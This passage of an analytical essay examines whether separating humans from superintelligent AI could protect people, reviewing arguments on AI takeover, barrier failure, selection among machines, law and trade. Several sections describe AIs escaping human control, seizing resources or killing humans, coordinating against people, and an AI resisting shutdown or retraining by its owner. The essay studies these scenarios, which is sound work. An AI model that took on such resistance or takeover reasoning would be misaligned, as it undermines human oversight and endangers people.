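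Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure for years. If he is right, the AI could leave the forests alone and get the same energy by collecting sunlight for ten days. Vladimir Nesov, who has written about humanity's prospects under superintelligence, estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are reachable and that delay loses one every few years. If "a few" means three, a ten-day delay would lose about two trillionths of the total.

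In a comment on Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the energy in living things negligible. He is more worried about pollution and climate damage from industry growing at full speed. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AIs by closer to a month than a year. By Nesov's figures, they would lose about seven trillionths of the galaxies they could otherwise reach if they were delayed by a month.

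A month's delay would matter much more if several AIs were racing one another. A lead of a few days adds almost nothing to what AIs as a group will eventually have, but Christiano notes that it might give one of them a much larger share. He thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die out after an AI takeover. Soares expects such conflicts to be short because one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. Schmidhuber predicts a great variety of AIs with partly conflicting goals and intense competition among them. If he is right, these AIs will have the strongest reasons to hurry while they are still on Earth.

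People could also be a threat to an AI during this period, like the humans with the switch in the earlier example. Soares argues that a civilization that has just built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI might find it easier to get rid of us than to watch us. Carl Shulman, who agrees with most of Christiano's case, answered that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human. That seems right for a society with the resources of the solar system, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has only just escaped human control and may have few machines to spare.

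### How much an AI would have to care

An AI will spare people if the weight it gives their survival is greater than the share of its resources it would give up by sparing them. Once it has the whole Sun, a weight of a billionth might be enough. But if it is in a race and would lose a tenth of everything it could have by slowing down to protect the climate, the weight would have to be above a tenth. Slight concern could therefore protect people very well in the long run but not in the first few years.

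Christiano thinks AIs would quite likely care slightly about humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment or respecting gods that they doubt exist. He expects advanced AIs to have messy preferences too, so that few would give exactly zero weight to the civilization that made them. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%.

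Yudkowsky agrees that an AI "would only need to care for us by a very tiny fraction" to spare us. But in *Transcript* he says that making it care a tiny bit is basically the same problem as making it care completely. He compares this to a computer that usually runs an old operating system and only occasionally runs Windows 11, since somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11. Soares also considers the task almost as hard as full alignment.

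The comparison is a good one if the AI has to promote everything that makes human life go well, but leaving people alone may require less. A walker can avoid a bird's nest without knowing what makes a bird's life good. Similarly, an AI that kept the Earth's sunlight, air and climate within their present range would give people most of what they need from it without understanding friendship or justice. Designers would have a shorter program to write, in Yudkowsky's terms, but they would still have to get this goal into the AI, with no better way of doing so, and make it last.

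An AI that cared a little might also care about the wrong thing. Soares thinks an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans and replace us with a version it preferred, as people who loved nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. Wei Dai asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of other human-like desires, such as the desire to enjoy power over others. An AI with such desires might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

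In 2025 Nesov gave a reason to expect AIs to have roughly the right kind of concern for humanity. Developers train language models on human writing and then try, with partial success, to give them human values. Even weak results might lead AIs to see humanity as people would probably see a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would not want it to die out if we could save it safely with very few resources. People do drive species to extinction, but Nesov observes that the ones they neglect tend to take a lot of resources to preserve.

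Yudkowsky had already called the idea that human writing might pass on human values a distant glimmer of hope. An AI trained to predict what people write probably knows a lot about what they value, but he sees no obvious way to make that knowledge into the AI's own goal. Nesov's claim is weaker than the one Yudkowsky doubts, since it requires only a faint and accidental effect. Nesov still puts the probability of extinction at about 20%, and expects that surviving humans would permanently control only a tiny part of the universe.

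An AI could also save humanity without saving the people now alive. Nesov notes that an AI in a hurry to industrialize the Earth might store everyone as digital copies and rebuild them when it was more convenient. An AI that wanted to use even fewer resources could let everyone die and later restart the species from genetic records and internet archives, preserving the future of humanity with almost none.

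The separation argument's fourth premise was that the separation would last even though the AI does not share our values. When AIs are free to come back for our sunlight, that is true only if they have minimal alignment, meaning the little an AI would have to care about humans, or about a border, to leave humans alone. Yudkowsky asks why, if designers could instil such concern, anyone would need the solar system to be large. One answer is that its size determines how strong the concern must be. An AI with sunlight to spare might need to give us a billionth of its concern, whereas one that could live only on the Earth might need to give us half. Abundant sunlight therefore removes most of the difficulty if the hard part of alignment is getting that concern to outweigh the AI's other goals, but it hardly helps if the hard part is getting an AI to care about the right thing at all.

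### Moving people instead of machines

People could also separate from AI by leaving the Earth. In a 2024 paper discussed in Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett supports settling other planets. He suggests that advanced AI may destroy most technological civilizations before they spread beyond one planet, which would help explain why astronomers have found no sign of any. He estimates that, if so, a civilization is detectable for only 100 to 200 years. Settlements on several worlds would give people somewhere to survive a disaster on Earth, and isolated places to study advanced AI without immediately endangering everyone.

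Garrett acknowledges that AI is advancing quickly and space technology slowly, so people may have superintelligence before they have independent settlements. He thinks we may even need superintelligence to help us build the settlements, in which case they would not yet exist as a refuge when the danger began.

Another weakness of a test station on Mars is that its researchers would want to send their results home. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach the Earth, which would make conversation slow, but the AI could still send a persuasive message or a harmful program. Distance would protect the Earth best from physical accidents, such as a runaway factory, and only while the AI had no way to travel.

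Elon Musk reportedly heard this objection in 2012, while showing Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, around the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said a Mars colony would let people escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. According to Gizmodo, Hassabis answered that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity there too. Musk had apparently not thought of this, and Business Insider reports that he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. Both outlets retell the same New York Times account, so they don't confirm each other, but the objection is sound regardless of who made it.

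A space colony could still save people from a disaster confined to the Earth, such as an engineered disease. It would be a poor refuge from the AIs that Schmidhuber, Tipler and Bardi describe, because those AIs would be going to the same places. Tipler expects AIs rather than humans to colonize the Moon and Mars, or perhaps to take them apart, and Bardi lists Mars among the places where AIs might mine. People on Mars would need metals, electricity and a great deal of machinery, much the same things the AIs would be there for, whereas on Earth people can live on air, rain and soil, which machines have little use for.

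## Whether a barrier would last

Premise 4 of the separation argument requires AIs that settle elsewhere to stay away permanently, but they could come back. The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that they would return. He discusses a barrier between the living world and the machine world as part of a larger argument that nobody can make a self-sufficient general AI safe in the long run.

### Landry's barrier argument

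The argument runs as follows:

1. Machines and living things need different conditions.
2. Living things can therefore survive only if a barrier keeps the two environments apart.
3. Only the machines could maintain that barrier.
4. The barrier must never fail.
5. Humans have nothing to offer the machines in exchange for maintaining it.
6. The machines will therefore not maintain it.

Landry argues from chemistry that machines and living things need different conditions. Carbon compounds, on which life depends, generally react between about −100 and 500°C, while the rocky silicon compounds he expects people to build machines from react between about 500 and 3,000°C. Machines would also do better without oxygen and water, which rust them. But people already live a few streets from steelworks that melt iron at more than 1,500°C, because walls hold in the heat. Different needs become dangerous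 when machines change the wider environment, for example by removing oxygen from the air. Whether that happens depends on how many machines there are and where they work.

Landry also thinks the two worlds must stay apart because living things recycle their atoms and machines don't. Fungi feed on a fallen tree, but no organism breaks down circuit boards, so nothing would return the machines' atoms or limit the number of machines. The difference is real, but machines could get most of their silicon, iron and copper from rock that living things hardly use.

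One objection to Landry's argument is that machines could use the rest of the solar system, much of which is already airless. Its defenders answer that a population doesn't make a single decision. An invasive species in Australia won't leave just because there is another island to live on. Even if many AIs left the Earth, some could stay and use the mines and factories already here. This is a good answer to the hope that all AIs will leave because most of them would be better off in space, but it doesn't show that AIs couldn't agree on a border and enforce it against one another.

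Landry expects the machines to have much more energy than we do and to be made of harder materials, so people could not keep them behind a barrier that the machines no longer wanted. That seems right for AIs with factories throughout the solar system. Some barriers, such as the distance between the Earth and the Moon, need no maintenance, but distance only delays an AI that wants to cross it. For the separation to last, the AIs would have to remain willing to stay away.

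Landry thinks the barrier must be perfect, because one machine that got through a tiny gap could copy itself until it had consumed everything alive. However, the machine would have to multiply first, and the AIs guarding the border might stop it. Suppose that machines cross in one year out of ten and the guards destroy 99% of the intruders before they multiply. The yearly chance of a fatal breach is then 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%.

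Finally, Landry divides everything people sell into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and argues that machines would need none of these from us. A commenter on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an online essay, similarly expected humans to survive only through benevolence, not economic competition. But even if trade gave AIs no motive to maintain a barrier, they might have another. People maintain nature reserves for animals that have nothing to trade, and an AI that cared slightly about humans could maintain a barrier for a similar reason.

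### Does a shared metabolism produce shared goals?

One reader of an online summary of Landry's argument objected that it merely restated the alignment problem. In the reader's view, the argument showed that an AI will not look after people who are no use to it unless somebody makes it care about them, which alignment researchers already believed. The reader asked why nobody could make an AI care.

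Landry replied that an agent needs energy from its surroundings to do anything, so alignment depends on metabolism, by which he means how something takes in energy and uses it to keep itself going. He proposed as a general rule that two agents' goals converge over time the more metabolism they share, and diverge the less they share. Machines share almost none of our metabolism, so he expects their goals to move away from ours whatever goals designers give them at the start.

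Part of this argument is plausible. People have a strong reason to protect the air and the climate because they depend on them to survive. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an online summary of the thinking of Landry and his colleagues, suggests that this dependence is why humanity has any hope of not destroying its environment. An AI that didn't need breathable air or crops would not have this reason to protect the environment.

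But it fails as a general rule. Gause's two species of *Paramecium* had much the same metabolism, and one died out because both ate the same food. Plants and animals get their energy in very different ways, yet each uses gases the other gives off. A shared need gives two populations a reason to protect the same resource, but also a reason to fight over it. The rule also doesn't explain why an AI would let its goals change. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would have good reason to keep its successors interested in chess.

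### Selection without intention

Landry's explanation is a wider thesis called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the physical material that a mind runs on. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an online introduction, defines it as the theory that a general AI will gradually change under strong evolutionary pressure to expand, eventually making the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. Unlike instrumental convergence, which is about the means an AI would choose for its goals, the thesis is about which machines survive and multiply, whatever anyone chose.

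Remmelt, who posts under that name and calls Landry his mentor, describes a self-sufficient AI as a population of parts, including chips, programs and the factories that replace them. The parts wear out, and their replacements can differ because the AI keeps learning new code and producing new hardware. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that produce more of them, and over time these become common. Landry adds, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, that nothing in the machine has to represent this spread as a goal, just as an animal can build a good nest without knowing why it builds nests.

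Suppose that one of two designs for a cooling unit also dries the air, which makes nearby machines last longer. If equal numbers of factories start with each design, and those using the drying design multiply 2% faster each year, they will outnumber the others by about 20,000 to one after 500 years. This can happen without any machine wanting a dry atmosphere.

According to Remmelt, Landry estimates that such selection would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. Remmelt expects it to work quickly because machines would start with ready-made programs instead of evolving from nothing, could copy code while moving very little matter, and could produce new hardware within days or months. These reasons suggest that machines would evolve faster than animals, but they aren't enough to estimate a date for extinction.

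One of Remmelt's readers answered that deliberate design already works much faster than selection. A superintelligence could keep many copies of itself, have them check one another's software and switch off any copy that had changed. Remmelt accepted that this works for simple errors, such as a single wrong digit in memory, but not for ambiguous ones, such as harmful interactions between automated factories. He also argued that an error-correcting system leaves behind the errors it can't detect, so those spread, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

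*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the thesis in nine steps. Several commenters agreed that the crux is the fifth, which holds that an AI would need more control to preserve its values than any system can have. The post aims to show only that the thesis is plausible, and it illustrates this step with two examples from physics rather than proving it. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules because the molecules' movements average out, but they can't predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another because tiny errors keep growing. If an AI's effects on the world are like the three bodies' orbits, small mistakes could become large ones. *Lenses of Control*, a follow-up post, concludes that growth would eventually override any goal that conflicted with it.

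But control doesn't always require such predictions. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather, by correcting the temperature whenever it drifts. AIs could similarly measure the Earth's air, water and temperature and reverse any change. Remmelt responds that life also depends on countless subtler conditions that no control system could cover. He may be right, but a slow, unnoticed change leaves more time for correction than a sudden one. Selection among machines gives good reason to expect pressure against a border, but nobody has shown that the pressure must overcome it.

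### How often a barrier may fail

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* suspected that the supposed proofs relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. The post's author denied this. But long periods still matter if a barrier "must never fail", because even a small yearly risk can add up.

Let *h*₁ be the chance of a fatal breach in the first year, *h*₂ the chance in the second if there has been none so far, and so on. The chance that people survive *n* years is

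(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_*n*).

The next table starts each case at a yearly risk of 0.1% and changes only what happens afterward.

| Yearly chance of a fatal breach | Survival after 1,000 years | Survival after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| Halves every century | 87% | 87% |
| Is 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Halves every year | 99.8% | 99.8% |

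If the risk halves every year, the yearly chances are 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.2%. In general, as long as no single year makes disaster certain, people have some chance of surviving forever if and only if the sum of the yearly risks is finite. In the third row the sum is infinite, so a breach is certain eventually, but the sum grows so slowly that the total risk after a billion years is only about 2%.

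The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the yearly risk stays constant. An imperfect barrier can last only if it keeps improving.

Guards might well improve with experience. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of Landry's view pointed out that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight even after two earlier crashes had drawn more attention to safety. The case shows that experience doesn't remove every risk, but experience could still reduce the risk.

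Growth in the number of machines is a more serious difficulty. If there were 10 trillion machines, each able to cause a fatal breach independently, the yearly risk per machine would have to be one in 10 quadrillion to keep the total at 0.1%. If the number of machines then doubled every year, the risk per machine would have to fall by three quarters every year for the total to halve each year.

Repeated checks could make failures very rare. If three independent safeguards each fail once in a million times, all three fail together once in a quintillion times. But a design mistake shared by all three could defeat them at once, and an AI with trillions of copies may repeat the same mistake trillions of times. How long a barrier lasts therefore depends on both how rare and how independent the AIs' failures are.

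### Selection and exposure in a mathematical model

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model selection among AIs more precisely. Their AIs have two ways of using resources. Aligned activity provides a service to humans, while self-directed activity goes entirely into the AIs' own replication. Let *f* be the aligned share of AI activity and *ν* the number of AIs per human, counted in units of computing power. Human population growth per generation, measured as a logarithm, is

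*γ* + *Λ*(*ν*)[*fβ*₊ − (1 − *f*)*β*₋].

Here *γ* is how fast humans would grow without AI, *β*₊ is how much aligned activity helps them, and *β*₋ is how much self-directed activity harms them. The exposure, *Λ*(*ν*), is how strongly AI activity affects human growth. It is zero when there are no AIs and rises as they become more numerous relative to humans, either towards a ceiling or without limit.

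The aligned share that keeps the human population from shrinking at a given exposure *λ* comes from setting the growth rate to zero:

*f* = (*β*₋ − *γ*/*λ*) / (*β*₊ + *β*₋).

Lo and Zhao define the share required for human survival by replacing *λ* with the ceiling on exposure. They assume that the AIs could outgrow humans even without human help. Under this assumption, both populations grow without limit if the actual share is above the required one, but the human population shrinks towards zero if it is below.

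For example, let *γ* be 0.1 and let *β*₊ and *β*₋ both be 1.

| Exposure | Aligned share needed to stop the human population shrinking |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | None |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 45% |
| Unlimited | 50% |

The top row is a version of the separation argument. If exposure always stays below *γ*/*β*₋, which is 0.1 here, humans survive even if no AI ever helps them. The other rows show what happens if a barrier works at first but later lets exposure rise. Doubling exposure from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the required share from zero to a quarter.

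In the model, exposure depends only on the number of AIs per human, not on distance. To represent a barrier, exposure would need a low cap that held however many AIs there were. With 1,000 times as many AIs per person, each AI would have to affect people about a thousandth as much. The same condition appeared in the competition equations.

The model also explains why selection might favour aligned AIs. Occasionally, a failure in something shared, such as a program or power supply, hits every AI of the same type. If humans prefer to restore the AIs that have helped them, helping insures an AI against such a failure. Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in one AI generation and *c* the fraction of an AI's resources that helping uses. In the best case, humans always restore the right AIs, the AIs can't restore themselves, and humans give no other rewards. Selection then favours an aligned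 share of *p*/*c*, up to a maximum of 1. With *p* at 0.02 and *c* at 0.1, the share is 20%, which is too little for any exposure of 0.2 or more in the table.

The favoured share falls if AIs can repair themselves. In the same example, it reaches zero once their own capacity for repair is about a fifth of what humans provide to each AI. The share can also fall without any new technology, because a growing population of AIs has to divide a limited amount of human help. If the AIs' own capacity starts at 5% of the help each gets from humans, the share is about 15%. If the AI population then quadruples, each AI gets a quarter as much human help, and the share drops below 1%.

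This is a problem for separation because humans can't restore AIs behind a complete barrier, so helping humans would use those AIs' resources and bring them nothing in return. Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly aligned AIs decline relative to self-directed ones when humans treat all AIs alike, and the result is the same when humans help none of them. If alignment takes 5% of an AI's resources and AIs go through 50 generations in one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its former level in that time. A barrier that kept exposure low would therefore remove the pressure that favoured aligned AIs, and people would face the consequences if the barrier later failed.

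AIs that kept to a border could also be at a disadvantage, since they would miss out on whatever others gained by crossing it. But the disadvantage might be small. If it were 0.1% instead of 5%, their relative numbers would fall by only about 5% in a human generation, which would give guards much more time to act against the AIs that crossed.

Low initial exposure can help people who are still in contact with AIs. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the aligned share starts too low for humans to survive in the long run, but AIs are still few enough for the human population to grow. A larger population can give the AIs more help after failures, which makes alignment more valuable to them. Meanwhile, the AIs multiply and exposure rises. The aligned share reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulated histories. Two histories with identical settings ended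 differently because the AIs suffered five failures in the first generation in one history and a single failure in the other. Complete separation would also give people time, but it would not give the AIs a reason to become more aligned.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume, rather than derive, that self-directed activity harms humans and that the harm grows with the number of AIs. Their AIs don't reason about the future, and in the main results on coexistence they adjust at once to whatever behaviour selection favours. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of plausible-looking parameter values, the aligned share was high enough in only 2.4% of them. More favourable ranges for four of the parameters raised the figure to 99.7%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody knows the true values.

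### Mutual fear

Mutual fear could bring down a barrier even without selection or a wish for our resources. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued that expansion into space could make catastrophic war more likely. The philosopher Émile Torres, writing as Phil Torres, argued that space settlements would develop into very different civilizations with terrible weapons, too far apart for any common government to keep the peace. Each would have reason to attack first. The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied that this picture, which resembles Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a government, was largely flawed.

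The debate is about settlements founded by humans, but the same fear could arise between humans and AIs. The earlier calculation about the switch also applies to a surprise attack. Suppose an attack would destroy everything one side has, worth 100, and that side would lose 10 by attacking first. Attacking first is then the better choice if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10%. Each side may also become more suspicious because it knows the other is making the same calculation.

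This result depends on a first attack succeeding. If either side could survive one and strike back, attacking would be more dangerous and less useful. AIs scattered across the asteroid belt would be hard to destroy in one blow, so human weapons might pose little threat to them, while people on one planet would be more vulnerable.

Soares argued that AIs might still fear that humans would build a rival. One of Remmelt's readers suggested that a friendly superintelligence could run most of its machinery on uninhabited planets, while making sure from a distance that people did not launch an AI that threatened it. This might prevent a war, but the separation would be only partial, because the superintelligence would have to watch people and sometimes stop them. It could do so without harming anyone only if it cared enough about them to choose gentle methods.

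### People who would open the border

Some people might side with the AIs. In *The Hypocrisy of "AI Alignment" Talk*, Mawhorter (2025) writes that he would welcome AIs as comrades but not as overlords or servants, and that if either of those arrived, he would do his best to help them become comrades. He doubts that general AI is near, and he is not discussing a barrier, but someone with his sympathies could easily regard sealed-off AIs as prisoners. Others would have more ordinary motives to breach the barrier, like the parents of a child with leukaemia who suspect that the AIs have a treatment.

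A barrier that any one person could open would not last long. If each of 8 billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of wanting to open it and managing to, there would be about eight openings a year. For a barrier to last, opening it would have to require equipment or agreement that few people could get. Even then, governments and companies might have the means and the motive to open it. Landry says on The Jim Rutt Show that competition pushes them to build general AI, and it could push them to open the barrier in the same way. For example, a country that expected its rival to ask the AIs for weapons would have a reason to ask first.

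Even if nobody decided to open a barrier, people could also lose the ability to keep it closed. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao model humans who either maintain the ability to live without AI or rely on it. Independent humans have fewer offspring in normal times, but only they reproduce when AI fails. Selection favours an independent share equal to the chance of a failure divided by the fraction of offspring lost to independence. If AI fails in 3% of human generations and independence reduces offspring by 30%, the share is 10%. Real people decide how much to rely on AI rather than simply inheriting the habit, but the incentive is similar. People who received nothing through the barrier would have to stay independent. Under partial separation, however, useful goods and answers would keep arriving, and the longer they came without an accident, the more wasteful independence would seem.

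## Borders kept by law, trade or respect

An AI with no concern for people might still keep to its side of a border if an enforced law prohibited crossing it. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share our values. He wrote that if AIs get what they want mainly by trading, we shouldn't care much exactly what they want.

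### Retiring among robots

Hanson compares choosing future robots with choosing a country to move to. Someone who had to emigrate would look for useful work, cheap goods and protection from thieves, and probably wouldn't start by examining the inhabitants' values. While robots are about as capable as we are, he thinks we should want them to be productive partners. Once they are vastly more capable, we would be more like people choosing where to retire, with few skills to sell and mainly needing neighbours who respected our property. Our savings could then buy a "comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

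Chalmers answered in a footnote that an AI that was much more powerful than us and had sufficiently different values would have little incentive to obey our laws. Its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. He later added that people may not have enough to offer such AIs, and that the history of invaders and indigenous peoples gives little reason to expect the stronger side to respect the weaker side's laws.

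One of Hanson's readers questioned why designers who could make robots value obeying the law would not give them other values too. Law can therefore replace value alignment only if obedience is easier to instil than our other values, or if AIs would have their own reasons to obey.

### Law among the strong

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an online essay, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. A strong agent that attacks a weak one then has to face everyone else. To rob the weak safely, it would have to persuade a majority to change sides at the same time, and anyone it approached could report it. The group's members don't need to be human or kind for this to hold.

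AIs strong enough to rob humans may still have reason not to, because they could be robbed next. Imagine 1,000 equally powerful AIs, each with property worth 100, and a human population too weak to affect a fight. Robbing the humans would bring each AI 5, but it would also show that a majority can loot a minority. If each AI then has a 10% chance of being in the next minority and losing everything, its expected loss is 10, so it does better by defending the law.

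This protection disappears if one AI, or a small alliance, is stronger than all the others combined. It may also depend on sympathy and conformity, which AIs might lack. The essay's guess is that law still does a good deal to protect groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. But the evidence it gives is thin, and those groups live among people who have some sympathy for them.

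The essay's most serious problem for the separation argument is that a clear line between humans and AIs could help the AIs coordinate against humans. Such a line is what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option people converge on without discussion because it stands out. If everyone can see where humans end and AIs begin, each AI can expect the others to take the AIs' side. Robbing humans would also look like a special case rather than the first of many robberies. In the example, if the robbery raised each AI's risk of being robbed later by only 2%, the expected loss would be 2 and the gain would still be 5, so every AI would join in.

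The essay concludes that giving humans and AIs different laws or separate systems, as if they were foreign nations, would be terrible, and that people might be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson similarly advises making the difference between "them" and "us" less noticeable and keeping peace with AIs through the same institutions that AIs use among themselves. He puts most hope in contracts for retirement and inheritance, because AIs that relied on contracts would be reluctant to weaken them. On this view, separating humans from AIs would remove one of the AIs' better reasons not to rob us.

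### Zones for humans and machines

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a legal form of separation in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). He calls it a libertarian utopia, and it is one of twelve futures in the book. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes it as a world where humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace "thanks to property rights". Some zones are only for machines, some are only for humans, and others are mixed. People who want nothing to do with AI can stay in a human-only zone, while those who want its medicines or its company can move to a mixed one. This would avoid much of the loss that full separation would impose on the sick.

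Tegmark doubted that the arrangement would last. One weakness is that owners may sell. If people in the human-only zones sold 1% of their remaining land to AIs each year, humans would still own about 37% of the original land after a century and less than 1% after 500 years, without any AI breaking a law. A ban on such sales would stop this, but it would limit the property rights that are supposed to keep the peace, and someone would have to enforce it against buyers who could offer enormous prices.

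Human wealth could also lose its value even if the law remained intact. A reader of "Chalmers Reply #2" suggested that hyperinflation would wipe out people's savings and leave them to live on what they could earn. Hanson's retirees are safe only if the AIs that run the economy also protect the currency, or if the retirees own things that keep their value.

### A game in which both sides attack

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think existing law would make conflict between humans and AIs more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* they consider AIs that are at least as intelligent as humans, somewhat misaligned and moderately powerful. Such an AI would legally be a company's property. An AI whose goals overlapped with its owner's by 40% would be worth much less to the owner than a replacement with 80% overlap, so the owner would want to switch it off or retrain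 it. The AI would expect this and have good reason to resist, which would give people, including governments, even more reason to stop it.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs here are invented. The humans' payoff is listed first and the AI's second.

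| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Humans attack | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the AI stays peaceful, humans get 60 by attacking and 50 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 20 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 20 instead of 50.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be shut down. They also doubt that giving AIs only basic protections, such as a right not to be switched off arbitrarily, would help. People could not credibly promise to respect such rights as AIs became more capable, and the rights would benefit the AI only by taking something from humans. In the table, each side would need at least 60 from peace to have no reason to attack, but peace produces only 100 in total, so at least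 one side will have a reason to attack however the total is divided.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, all of which corporations already have. Courts could enforce ordinary bargains between humans and AIs, though not a promise not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. For example, people might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. The AI would need property rights to keep what it earned. Each bargain would leave both sides slightly better off, and over many years these gains could become enormous.

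If future trade is worth 20 to each side and an attack by either would end it, peace is worth 70 to each, more than the 60 from a successful surprise attack. Attacking is no longer the best choice against a peaceful opponent. With these numbers, it is still the best choice against an opponent who attacks, so each side needs some trust in the other. Staying peaceful is better only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If trade is worth 50 to each, the required chance falls to one third.

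This remedy requires more contact with AIs, while separation reduces it. Humans and AIs at opposite ends of a divided universe could have excellent property laws but still have nothing to gain from each other. People who partly separated from AI would have some trade to lose, but less than if they dealt with AIs every day.

The remedy also depends on humans having something to trade, and Landry denies that they would. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic principle of comparative advantage. If an AI can earn 1,000 in an hour by designing spacecraft, it does better to pay a plumber 50 to mend a pipe than to spend an hour mending it, even if it is the better plumber. This shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that the plumber will earn enough to live on. If the land and power that support the plumber would be worth 200 a day to the AI, and the plumber's work saves it 100 a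 day, the AI gains by taking the land and power unless something makes the theft a net loss.

### How little might protect us

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks what happens as humans lose one form of protection after another. He considers a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants human-owned zinc, perhaps to make paper clips. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

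| What protects humans | What the AI does | When this works |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing costs humans less than the theft would |
| They can move to a rival AI's territory | Takes a limited share | The AI is patient |
| They have no escape, but the AI wants their future output | Takes a limited share, like a tax | The AI is patient |
| The AI has one chance to steal, but they have not made the zinc yet | Pays in advance | The AI values the later delivery enough |

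In the first case, humans can hurt the AI more than it would gain from theft, but it will believe their threat only if they would carry it out. If a theft would do humans 10 units of harm and punishing it would do them 15, they will let the theft pass, and the AI will know this.

Punishment fails against an AI much stronger than any government. In the second case there are several such AIs, and people who lose everything to one can move part of their production to another. This gives the local AI a reason to take less. Thompson calls the resulting competition a "market for theft". In the third case people are trapped, perhaps because the AIs have colluded. What protects them is the AI's interest in future production, since people robbed of everything would have less reason, or less ability, to produce anything next year. The economist Mancur Olson called a ruler's stake in what his subjects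 produce an "encompassing interest".

The same calculation covers both cases. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets every year if it takes only a limited share. Its discount factor, *δ*, is the value it gives now to one unit next year. Taking a limited share is better if

*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*),

which is the same as

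*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI will restrain itself as long as *δ* is at least two thirds. At a *δ* of 0.95, limited taking is worth 800 to it and complete theft 290. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can copy itself and has no natural lifespan. He also warns that giving an AI only short-term goals to make it safe may remove its reason to leave people anything. The warning would apply to the AI in the closed room if it escaped, because its goal covers only the current episode.

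In the last case the AI can steal only once, so it gains nothing by keeping humans productive. Humans respond by producing only what they need to survive, and the AI must pay in advance if it wants more. The trade is worth *E* to the AI, ignoring people is worth *I*, and *β* is the value it places now on one unit delivered later. It will pay in advance if *β* is at least *I*/*E*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, *β* has to be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, who are poor but survive because they have almost nothing worth stealing.

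Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But his third case rests on an assumption about *s* that may be false. After the theft, the AI could run its own mines on the land that people had used. If it then got 50 a year instead of 10, complete theft would be worth 1,050 at a *δ* of 0.95, more than the 800 from limited taking. Patience would then make matters worse, because a patient AI would care more about getting 10 more than limited taking provides in every later year. The AI would therefore protect the people it takes from only while they produce more for it than it could get by replacing them.

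The fourth case has a similar gap. People who make only enough for themselves have no zinc to steal, but they still occupy land and use sunlight, and an AI can take both without waiting for anyone to produce them. As in the dispute about how much sunlight an AI would leave us, its indifference is not enough to keep us safe if it can use what we need to live.

An AI that spared people could still treat them badly. Thompson considers an AI that enslaves people and argues that it would provide healthcare, food and education where these made them more productive. By the same reasoning, it would have no motive to support people who could never produce anything, such as someone in the last stage of dementia.

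### Compromise without shared goals

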